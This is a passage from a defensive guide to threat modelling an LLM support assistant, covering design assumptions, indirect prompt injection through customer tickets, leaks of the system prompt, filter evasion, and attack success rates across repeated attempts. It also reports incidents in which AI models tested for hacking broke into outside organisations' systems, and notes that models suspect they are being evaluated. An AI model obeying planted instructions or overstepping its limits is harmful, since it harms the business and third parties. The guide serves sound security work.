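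The captures show only the routes those requests took. A branch in the code that runs once a month, or only when a search finds nothing, won't appear. The practitioner can find these branches by comparing the captures with the prompt assembly code, and then try to trigger them.

With the inventory and the marked captures, she can draw the data flow diagram. How much detail to include is a matter of judgement, but GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* gives two helpful examples. The first shows software in a customer's cluster of machines that "talks to" GitLab, drawn as a single box. This is correct but reveals few specific threats. The second splits the box into a proxy, a server, the main application and a storage service, and labels each arrow with the kind of connection. GitLab considers this enough to start with. A diagram of the support assistant should likewise show more than a customer,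 a model and a database. It helps to use solid lines for flows seen in a capture and dotted lines for flows known only from the code or from conversation.

The developers then correct the drawing. They are more likely to find mistakes if the practitioner asks them to trace one request through it than if she asks whether it looks right. Someone who edits the help articles and someone who manages the live settings should also be there, since they may know routes that the developers have forgotten. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* tells teams to document data flows, trust boundaries and tool permissions during the design phase. A practitioner who arrives after that phase has to reconstruct all of this, so the diagram should carry the date and the version of the system it describes.

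### Where to start when time is short

A team can usually find more threats in a finished diagram than it can discuss before release. Going through the elements one by one with STRIDE is thorough, but the team may spend its only afternoon on minor threats. Microsoft recommends starting with assets, the things worth protecting, which it says include data, users' trust, and the integrity of instructions and actions. It also suggests asking what the system must never do. For the retailer, one answer might be paying out on an order the customer doesn't own.

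The best evidence for this order of work is a small study from the car industry. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) had two teams of industrial practitioners, seven people in all, analyse the same design, a system for updating the software in a vehicle's control units through a mobile app. After three hours of training, each team had six hours over two days, the first half meant for drawing the diagram and the second for analysing it.

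One team used ordinary STRIDE, looking for threats element by element and then ranking them. The other team used eSTRIDE, a variant that starts with assets. They added the important assets to the diagram and noted how high a priority it was to keep each one secret, unaltered or available. They then followed the high-priority assets from end to end and considered only threats to those priorities.

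| Result | STRIDE team | Asset-first team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| High-priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium-priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low-priority | 6 | 4 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats per hour | 3 | 2.6 |

The asset-first team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. It also described them better. The STRIDE team wrote that someone could hack the phone, while the asset-first team worked out what an attacker would collect and how he could use it. The STRIDE team found more of the lower-priority threats and finished about an hour early.

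By the end of the first day of analysis, however, the STRIDE team had found three high-priority threats and the asset-first team only one, because marking the assets took most of the session. A practitioner who may lose the second half of her time to a product launch should mark only two or three assets and begin looking for threats the same day.

Only one team used each method, so the difference could easily come from the people. The asset-first team had an extra member, a trainee, while the STRIDE team's domain expert arrived half an hour late on the second day. Some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, and the lead researcher judged the threats, though industrial experts checked her assessment. The study is a reason to try starting with assets, but it can't show that doing so will usually uncover twice as many serious threats.

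One of eSTRIDE's shortcuts is risky late in a project. Teams using the method skip threats to any element they assume is already protected by a security mechanism. At the retailer, the team would skip oversized refunds because the design document describes a check in the refund function, but that check doesn't exist. Someone should see the mechanism work in the running system before the team skips a threat.

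The practitioner would start from the money paid out in refunds and follow the diagram backwards. The refund function makes the payment, using an order number and an amount it takes from the model. The model's input is the assembled text, which includes tickets that any customer could have written. This path covers several of the most serious threats to the assistant. She can use STRIDE on the remaining elements if there is time.

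### Drafting a threat model with a language model

A team in a hurry will probably ask a language model to draft the threat model, and more tools for this are appearing. In *ThreMoLIA*, Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed one for applications that themselves contain language models. It retrieves a project's design documents, earlier threat models and lists of known threats, then has a language model write a threat model from them. They had so far tried only ChatGPT-3.5 on the description of a simple application, and they noted that the field had no agreed way to measure a threat model's quality.

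In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) later tested ThreMoLIA on applications that other people had deliberately made vulnerable, so they could check its results against a list of real flaws. They compared ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, with Microsoft's older Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE from a fixed library of threats. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. On a small cloud application, ThreMoLIA covered all seven known vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered four.

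The other application was a banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities, ten of them in an AI customer support feature. Microsoft's tool covered 35 of the 63. ThreMoLIA covered 46 when it had only the diagram, and 58 when the researchers gave it more documentation and merged the results of two configurations. ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten AI vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's tool covered none of them, which suggests that a tool built for ordinary software can miss an entire class of threats to AI features like this one.

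These figures measure how many known flaws a tool's threats covered. Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, reasoning that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. But a team that has to read the output before a deadline would care how many false alarms it contains. Adamov and colleagues were also testing their own tool, on only two applications. They renamed both, but GPT-5 may still have seen them in training.

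The researchers also prepared the diagrams themselves. A late project lacks an accurate diagram, and a model given the design document will analyse the system as designed. Santra and colleagues make this criticism of STRIDE GPT, which lists threats from a description and so misses whatever the description leaves out. A stronger model would not solve this, since no model can infer from the retailer's documents that a manager switched on product reviews in May.

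Some tools read code as well as descriptions. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system that scans a project's code repository and drafts attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. Its developers warn that the scanner may miss custom software that sits between components. In many LLM applications, the code that assembles prompts is custom software of this kind. The developers had not measured how often the system invents threats, and a panel of language models scored its results.

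Researchers have begun to build larger tests. *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 realistic deployments on Amazon's cloud, each with a written architecture, the code that sets up the infrastructure and a list of documented vulnerabilities. A late project still lacks that written architecture. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested o1, o3 and a version of Claude Sonnet on 24 written descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but did not match experts' depth and reliability. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

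GitLab uses an AI agent as its main way of creating threat models. The agent asks about a feature, then drafts a data flow diagram and a table of threats. The author confirms each threat. The feature's team must then check the draft against how the feature works, remove false alarms and add whatever the agent missed. The security team reviews it separately after that. The agent can also score a document against a 22-point checklist, but a complete document can still describe the system inaccurately. GitLab gives no figures for the agent's accuracy.

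All this works only if people can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, report a pilot in which 41 master's students judged 20 threats, half real and half bogus. Each student had advice from ChatGPT-3.5, a data flow diagram, both, or neither.

| Material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 |
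|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram only | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Model's advice only | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students who had the model's advice accepted more of the real threats and more of the bogus ones, and every one of them took the first answer the model gave. The groups were small, and most of the students with access to the model knew little about security. Current models give better advice than ChatGPT-3.5 did, but people's readiness to accept the first answer may not have changed as much. In Shostack + Friends' *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, Adam Shostack argues that language models' mistakes are easy to miss because their writing is confident enough to persuade readers and long enough to bore them. He still thinks such a tool might be better than no threat modelling, or than threat modelling by untrained people. He discloses that he advises a company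 that sells threat modelling tools.

A drafting tool is therefore most useful after the tracing, when it can work from a corrected diagram and marked captures. The practitioner should write down her own worst cases before she reads the draft, so that its list doesn't limit what she considers. She then has to check that every box and arrow in the draft matches a capture or the code, look up each account's permissions in the live settings, and test any control that the draft treats as working.

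## Design assumptions and how to recover them

A corrected diagram shows how the support assistant works, but not why anyone thought that design was safe. The reason is usually an assumption, such as "we can skip this check because only staff can edit that file". By the time the design is fixed, some of these assumptions are in an old document, some are only in people's heads, and some were made without anyone noticing. The practitioner has to infer them from the design decisions and check whether they are true.

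### Assumptions, decisions, requirements and constraints

Design documents often mix design assumptions with requirements, constraints and decisions. The table separates them, using the way the retailer's assistant handles help articles.

| Kind of statement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Something the system has to do | The assistant answers questions about returns from the retailer's own documents |
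| Constraint | A limit that the team has to work within | The documents stay in the help-desk software, because the retailer has paid for it until 2028 |
| Decision | A choice the team made between alternatives | The application copies retrieved passages into the model's input under the heading "company information" |
| Design assumption | Something that must be true for the decision to be safe | Only staff can write the passages that the application retrieves |

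The team chose the heading and could change it, but who can write the passages is a fact about the system, and the team may be wrong about it.

The same sentence can state an assumption or a requirement. If the developers add a check to the loading script that rejects any text from outside the staff, the assumption "only staff can write the passages" becomes a requirement, because the system now has to ensure it. The team then has a new assumption, that the check works. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, cite Lago and van Vliet's *Explicit Assumptions enrich Architectural Models* (2005) on how hard these categories are to separate. Van Landuyt and Joosen add that projects usually write down their requirements and constraints but leave their assumptions implicit.

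Doing nothing about a threat is also a decision that rests on assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen give the example of users who might deny their actions. A team that keeps a log assumes that the log is accurate and that nobody can alter it, while a team that ignores the threat assumes that its users are trustworthy or have no reason to deny anything.

Microsoft's book on secure development, which Van Landuyt and Joosen quote, defines security assumptions more narrowly, as "the guarantees you expect from the external dependencies". This definition would cover the company that supplies the retailer's model, but not the retailer's own manager, who can add a source of documents from a settings page.

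### A study of 640 assumptions

Van Landuyt and Joosen, of KU Leuven in Belgium, collected 640 assumptions from 96 STRIDE threat models of the same system. The system is an online service that generates documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post. Master's students made 91 of the threat models and security experts made five. The participants worked on paper from the same data flow diagram for up to two and a half hours and listed their assumptions on a separate sheet. To save time, they left out denial of service and elevation of privilege.

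Two people, working separately, then classified each assumption and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded how the participant had used the assumption, and whether its text contained a condition (what is true of the system), an effect (what this means for the threats), or both.

| Classification | Students' assumptions (602) | Experts' assumptions (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes threats | 58% | 74% |
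| Explains why a threat is present | 24% | 18% |
| Explains a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Use unclear | 2% | 5% |
| States only a condition | 70% | 58% |
| States only an effect | 5% | 5% |
| States both | 25% | 37% |

Most of the assumptions were therefore reasons not to consider a threat, and most did not name the threat. For example, "Passwords are encrypted" doesn't state which threat the encryption rules out, while "Repudiation by the print service poses no threat" names the threat but gives no reason for dismissing it. One participant gave both, writing that a process is immune to tampering through malicious parameters because the data flows are encrypted. That reasoning may be wrong, since encryption doesn't stop an authorised sender from sending malicious parameters, but a reader can check it because it is written down.

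Only about 4% of the assumptions mentioned the attacker explicitly, and another 5% did so implicitly. Trust in outside parties was almost as rare, explicit in 5% and implicit in 7%. Van Landuyt and Joosen regard this as a problem because attackers become more capable and trust in a supplier can change, so a team needs to revisit these assumptions.

The study is better evidence that people use assumptions in this way than of how often they do, and its percentages probably don't carry over to a real AI project. Only 41% of the students had some awareness of STRIDE before the exercise, and 85% found it difficult to specify assumptions. The experts' 74% represents 28 assumptions from five people, too few to compare with the students'. The system did not include a language model. Van Landuyt and Joosen also concede that the time limit may have encouraged people to exclude threats, though they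 argue that companies work under similar pressure.

### What happens when an assumption is false

When a team uses an assumption to exclude a threat from its threat model, nobody plans or tests a control for that threat. If the assumption turns out to be false, the team may have no defence against the threat. Van Landuyt and Joosen advise teams to systematically revisit every threat they excluded because of the false assumption. This is only practical if someone recorded which threats the assumption excluded, as well as the assumption itself. A team that recorded only "passwords are encrypted" and later learns they aren't has to guess which threats to restore.

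Late in a project, several decisions may depend on one assumption. The retailer's developers let the model request refunds partly because they believed it read only customers' questions and text written by staff. If customers can write some of the retrieved passages, the developers need to review both the heading in the prompt and the refund function.

Publishing assumptions lets outsiders find the false ones. SecureDrop, a system that news organisations use to receive documents from anonymous sources, publishes its assumptions in its threat model, which Van Landuyt and Joosen use as an example. Such openness is unusual, and according to *What do you assume?* (2024), a paper on security-related assumptions, many assumptions in software are made impromptu and left unstated.

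### Recovering assumptions from decisions

Researchers had methods for this before LLM applications existed. Roeller, Lago and van Vliet (2006), in *Recovering architectural assumptions*, developed one for finding undocumented assumptions in existing software. A practitioner with little time can use a simpler procedure for each important decision:

1. Name the decision in one sentence, as the system runs today.
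2. Ask what must be true for the decision to be safe.
3. Ask who could make that false, including people who mean no harm.
4. Design a test that would fail if the assumption were false.
5. Record the impact if the assumption is wrong, and the person responsible for following it up.

Asking developers to list their assumptions may not produce much. *Architectural assumptions and their management in industry* (2017), a study of 24 software architects, confirmed an earlier finding that neither the term "architectural assumption" nor the concept is common in industry. The practitioner can more easily name a threat and ask why it can't happen. For example, if the practitioner asks why nobody has worried about a false returns policy in the index, a developer may answer that only support staff edit the articles. That answer is an assumption, and the practitioner already knows which threat it relates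 to.

This doesn't work if nobody knows the reason, which is likely when a language model wrote the code. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents a framework for exposing the choices a model makes when its instructions leave a gap, such as how to validate input or handle errors. The developer never asked for these choices and isn't told about them. They are decisions more than design assumptions, but nobody on the team can explain what makes them safe. The framework lists them in the same step that generates the code, so if the code already exists, the practitioner has to find them by reading it.

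A language model can suggest assumptions too. *HiddenLens* (2026) describes a system that looks for hidden assumptions in written requirements. Its developers warn that a model can generate assumptions that seem logical but aren't necessary for the project, so an analyst has to check them. Human annotators didn't always agree on whether an assumption was present. Their agreement scored 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and the developers say hidden assumptions are not always clearly different from what stakeholders implicitly expect.

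The list of assumptions can grow without limit, because every system depends on things like its electricity supply and the competence of its staff. The practitioner should keep an assumption only if learning that it was false would change what the team does.

### What to record

The record below is for the assumption about help articles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | The application copies retrieved passages into the model's input under the heading "company information" |
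| Assumption | Only staff can write the passages that the application retrieves |
| Who could make it false | Developers who edit the loading script, managers who can switch on new sources, anyone who takes over a staff account |
| Test | List every source in the live index and who can write to it; submit a harmless marked sentence from a customer's test account and see whether a search returns it |
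| Result | False, in the version running on 12 June |
| Impact if wrong | Restores two threats that the team had excluded: indirect prompt injection and false policy text |
| Who to talk to | The developer who maintains the loading script |
| Who is following up | The head of customer support |

The impact and the two people come from a template by Shostack, which Van Landuyt and Joosen describe. Shostack also advises teams to track assumption checks in the same system as their other work, so that the checks continue during later development. The test and result resemble fields in Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates*, a set of forms for threat models of AI agents, which marks each assumption as validated, unvalidated or invalidated. The decision and the question of who could make the assumption false are useful additions on a late project because they show what the team might have to change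 and whom to warn.

Agentic Threat Modeling also asks for a clear, falsifiable statement, such as "Only staff can write the passages that the application retrieves." One ticket written by a customer would prove this false if it appeared in the index, whereas people could argue indefinitely about whether "the index is trustworthy."

The result should refer to a particular version of the running system, not to a design document.

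### An assumption that a new data source made false

The assumption about help articles was true when the team made its decision. The index held only articles, which only support staff could edit, and a check in the first month would have confirmed this. Support tickets and product reviews were added to the index later, so customers' words now appeared under "company information". Nobody had changed the prompt assembly code, so someone reviewing only changes to that code would have missed the problem.

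If the assumption was worded carelessly, even someone who checked it every week could have missed the problem. "Only staff can edit help articles" is still true, but it covers only the original source, while the decision depends on every passage the application retrieves. An assumption should therefore cover everything the decision relies on, including sources not yet added.

An assumption that a colleague can make false from a settings page needs repeated testing. The retailer could run a nightly script that lists the sources in the live index and reports any new ones. The team can also link the assumption to the document store in its diagram, so that anyone who draws a new arrow into the store can look up the assumptions that depend on it. Van Landuyt and Joosen found that 65% of the assumptions they studied referred directly to an element of the diagram, and they point out that these need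 revision when the diagram changes. The team would still have to decide whether to remove the tickets or keep them with extra controls.

### A false assumption about a test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an assumption that was false from the start. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested its models' hacking ability on machines that were supposed to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, the machines did have access, and models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had run the models without their usual safeguards, which it says is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. It also says that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

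Besides the assumption, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first review missed some of the transcripts of runs with internet access, and a later search of those transcripts found a fourth incident.

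This assumption would have been fairly easy to test by trying to reach an outside address from each machine. It also involved two organisations, so it is important to name one person responsible for the result.

### An assumption that no test can confirm

A developer at the retailer might say that nobody would bother to plant instructions in a support ticket for a £50 refund. A participant in Van Landuyt and Joosen's study made a similar claim: "There is no point for an attacker to tamper with the dataflow for registration".

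No test can confirm a developer's assumption that strangers won't want to attack the system, though a single malicious ticket would disprove it. A red team can show that an attack works, but not whether anyone else would try it. If reviewers find no attempts in the logs, there may have been none, or nobody may have recognised them.

It is also easy to misjudge what attackers value. Van Landuyt and Joosen considered 6.5% of the students' assumptions clearly implausible, and both examples they quote are about the value of information. One was that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports show who has received and read a document. The other was that a payslip or invoice isn't very sensitive.

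The practitioner can identify the testable parts of the claim. Reading the refund code would show how much money one person could obtain in a day, and a short trial would indicate roughly how long it takes to write a ticket that works. At the retailer, the live system prompt now allows refunds of £200. If a script can file 100 successful tickets, the attacker could gain £20,000, and the developer's argument about £50 no longer applies. If the code instead enforced a low limit on total refunds, the attacker's motives would matter much less.

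The record should give assumptions that the team cannot test their own label, such as "cannot be confirmed", because "unvalidated" could also describe an assumption that someone plans to test next week. The team can use an untestable assumption to lower a threat's priority, but should keep the threat in the threat model. If the release depends on the assumption, someone with the authority to accept the risk should know that nobody can check it.

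## Assumptions about the model and its instructions

At the retailer, one sentence in the system prompt limits refunds, and the refund function pays whatever amount the model supplies. This is safe only if the model obeys that sentence no matter what a customer writes, even after the provider releases a new version. Teams make several such assumptions about a model and can test most of them on the finished system, though the result is usually a rate rather than a yes or no.

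### A secret system prompt

Developers tend to assume that the system prompt is as secret as the rest of the code on the server, because the application never displays it. They may therefore include information they would never show a customer, such as a discount code for complaints or the order value below which nobody checks a refund.

The model receives the system prompt every time it runs, and can repeat or paraphrase it. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that researchers have got several well-known models to reveal their system prompts, and that one GitHub user keeps a public list of them. He thinks it is unlikely that anyone can prevent this completely, partly because an attacker has to succeed only once. He also cites OWASP's advice not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control.

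The quickest way to test whether the system prompt needs to stay secret is to give it to a colleague outside the team and ask what a dishonest customer could do with it. If the answer is nothing, its secrecy doesn't matter. To detect leaks, the developers can also add a random string to the prompt and search the assistant's answers for it. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases, so an empty result doesn't show that the prompt is still secret.

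Removing a discount code from the prompt takes minutes, though the team should also cancel the code, since a customer may already have it. Moving the refund limit into the refund function takes little work because the function already receives the amount. Forty sentences of pricing rules are harder to move, because the developers would have to write and test code for each rule. If it would only be embarrassing for those rules to become public, the team can leave them in the prompt.

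### Priority for the developer's instructions

Demonstrations seem to confirm that a model puts the developer's instructions above other text, for example when the assistant politely declines a customer's demand for £500. Developers may also expect prompt injection to have a fix equivalent to parameterised queries, which ended most SQL injection, a similar attack on databases.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an argument against that expectation, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data or uses it in queries, so engineers can keep the two apart whatever a customer types. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from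 all the text so far. It does this in the same way for the developer's rule and the customer's ticket, so marking passages and training the model to rank them can make attacks less likely to work but can't rule them out.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but he thinks that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit the damage. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

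This argument rests on how current models work, and David C makes it cautiously, saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. A future design might process instructions and data separately, but for now, someone who claims to have fixed prompt injection has at best reduced its success rate. The threat model should replace "fixed" with a result such as "3 successes in 1,000 attempts, on the version of 12 June, with these test attacks". David C similarly advises buyers to beware of any product that supposedly "stops" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how they reduce it.

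The main remedy is to limit what a misled model can do, but Rescorla points out that this doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself. In 2025 a researcher found hidden instructions in 18 academic papers, some of them to give a positive review, apparently in the hope that reviewers would use a language model. At the retailer, an old ticket could make the assistant quote a false returns policy without using any tool.

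To test the assumption, the practitioner writes a harmless instruction that conflicts with the system prompt and puts it in each place where outsiders can write. Because the output varies, she runs the same request a few hundred times and counts how often the model follows the planted instruction. Correcting a misleading heading such as "company information" takes little work beyond rerunning the tests, but changing a product in which the model alone decides who is entitled to what takes much more.

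### Input and output filters

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that examines text before or after the main model processes it. Teams may favour a filter as a late defence against prompt injection because they can add one without changing the prompts or the tools. They may then assume that it stops the attacks.

The weakest kind of defence blocks known phrases. David C warns against it because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested more elaborate published defences and found that attackers could get past most of them by adapting to each one.

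Filters still reduce the success rate of attacks. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker that adapted to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without the company's extra safeguards and 2.09% with them, a cut of about 70%. Safeguards help less against repeated attempts. In an earlier test of Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, also described by VentureBeat, they lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a cut of about a quarter, though the two tests used different models and tasks.

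A filter can also stop an agent from doing its legitimate work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags, including the data the agent needed from it. Under one attack, an agent behind PromptGuard finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A support assistant that fails whenever someone plants a malicious ticket is safer than one that obeys the ticket, but an attacker can still put it out of service.

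The practitioner has to measure two rates on the existing system: the share of test attacks that get through and the share of legitimate messages that the filter blocks. She should also check where the filter runs. If it examines only what the customer types, old tickets and tool results reach the model unchecked. Moving it so that it runs after the prompt is assembled is usually a modest change, but adjusting it until the help desk stops complaining about blocked customers can take longer.

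A large collection of test attacks may not test a system thoroughly. In research reported by Help Net Security, two automated tools attacked the same small model. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 attacks that worked for one tool, and another copy on the 4,282 that worked for the other. They tried three new attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks already broke them. In the worst case, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. The same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The researchers attribute the difference partly to repetition, since a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. Forty tasks is a small sample, but a team can easily check its own collection for the same fault by sorting the attacks by technique before counting them.

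### Measured resistance to prompt injection

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures. TechFeed describes the benchmark Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

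The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. Opus 5.5 followed in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test.

A company's cheaper models can be less resistant to attack than its expensive ones. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched the expensive models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but in another benchmark, from Gray Swan, it resisted attacks less well than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 did. A retailer that wants quick, cheap answers is likely to choose such a model.

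Differences between companies are larger. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a December 2026 comparison by Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti doesn't state how many attempts the attackers had, so these figures can't be compared with those for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports older success rates as high as 92% for models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so that figure is a poor guide to its current models. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

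The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in the tests of Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt through a graphical interface. None of these tests covered a support assistant that reads old tickets and issues refunds. Published figures can help a team choose between models, but the team has to test its own application to find out how often attacks succeed there.

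### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still leave a system at risk if an attacker can try many times. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker against Anthropic's browser extension, which it describes as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, regardless of the results of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for a hundred and 95% for three hundred. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt, and an attacker could file 69 support tickets in an afternoon, or faster with a script.

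Real attempts are not independent, as a comparison of this formula with the published measurements shows.

| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
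| Opus 4.8, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the predictions, probably because the average combines easy and hard cases. If an attack always succeeds against one application in a hundred and never against the other 99, the average success rate is 1%, and it is still 1% after a thousand attempts on each application. Rewordings of a single trick have the same effect, since they tend to fail together.

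Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Once he finds a ticket that works, he can file it again and succeed with almost no further effort. Defenders may also notice the failures. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine his attack before it works.

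The formula therefore roughly estimates the risk from a determined attacker but overstates the risk from someone who repeats one idea. A threat model that gives a success rate should also give the number of attempts, the attackers' skill and whether they could adapt.

### How much newer models help

Newer models resist prompt injection better, so a product manager may argue that these problems will soon disappear. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate was 60% lower for Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8 with one attempt and 64% lower with 15, and it was zero in the browser test.

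Even if the 129 scenarios had been a random sample of real use, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true attack success rate as high as 2.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). They were not a random sample, and The Decoder reports near-immunity only for Anthropic's own software, so this result may not hold in a customer's application.

How much risk the improvement removes depends on how much harm one success does. Suppose an attacker files 100 tickets against the retailer's assistant, and assume in his favour that the benchmark rates apply and attempts are independent. He has a 39% chance of at least one success against Opus 4.8 and an 18% chance against Opus 5. With 1,000 tickets, the chances are 99% and 86%. His expected number of successes is 60% lower against Opus 5 in both cases, falling from five to two for the larger batch.

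If each successful attack costs the retailer one £20 voucher, 60% fewer successes means 60% lower losses, and the newer model may be enough. It may also be enough for a tool that drafts replies for staff from articles only staff can edit, because attackers get few chances and a person reads each draft. But the assistant's database account can read every customer's order. If one successful attack could expose all those orders, the retailer cares about the chance that at least one attack succeeds, and the newer model barely changes that chance against a persistent attacker.

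Rare failures can also happen without an attacker. Microsoft warns that a failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. The retailer, with 2,000 conversations a day, would see it about once in 500 days, so a small company can reasonably worry less about rare accidents than a large one. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers choose their targets and repeat their attempts.

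### A model that stays the same

Rescorla notes that a provider can change a remotely hosted model at will, and the customer can't look inside it. A team that has tested its model still tends to treat the result as permanent, because ordinary software does the same thing until somebody changes it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to an older model, Opus 4.8. These safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic also made the model less effective at helping to develop rival language models, using safeguards that "will not be visible to the user", as quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion. Anthropic later replaced these with a fallback to an Opus model, according to its changelog. On 12 June, customers lost all access to Fable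 5 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

The filters changed again in a later version. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Few questions about kettles would have triggered any of these safeguards, but a developer who wrote "Fable 5" in a settings file in June could not have known from the name which model would answer each request, or whether any model would.

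To test the assumption that the model stays the same, the practitioner checks whether the settings specify an exact version or a general name that the provider can redirect. She then saves perhaps 50 requests, including refunds and injection attempts, and runs each ten times to learn how much the answers normally vary. A later run can show whether the answers have changed by more than that. The saved requests should resemble real traffic, so that the model is less likely to suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

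Setting an exact model version and logging which version produced each response are small changes, but neither keeps a model available after its provider withdraws it. The team also needs someone to retest after updates for as long as the product runs.

### Replacing the model

A team may have to change models because the provider withdraws one, or may want to because a new one resists attacks better or costs less. For example, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Fable 5 in June. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 in November. Changing the model's name in the settings takes a minute, but much of the testing done on the old model doesn't apply to the new one.

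| Part | What the team has to redo | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Reread them, reword them where answers got worse, and test again | The developers adjusted the wording to suit the old model |
| Prompt assembly | Check the marks around each passage and what happens to long inputs | Formats and length limits differ between models |
| The team's own filters | Measure missed attacks and false alarms again | The new model may fail on different attacks and word its answers differently |
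| The provider's filters | Find out what they block and what the customer then receives | They can change with each version |
| Prompt injection tests | Repeat the old attacks and look for new ones | People found the old attacks by trying them on the old model |
| Quality tests | Repeat them all, including harmless requests that sound suspicious | A safer model may refuse more honest customers |
| Code that reads the output | Check amounts, order numbers and tool requests | Small differences in format can break it |

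The document index can usually stay as it is, unless the team also replaces the separate model that indexes the text.

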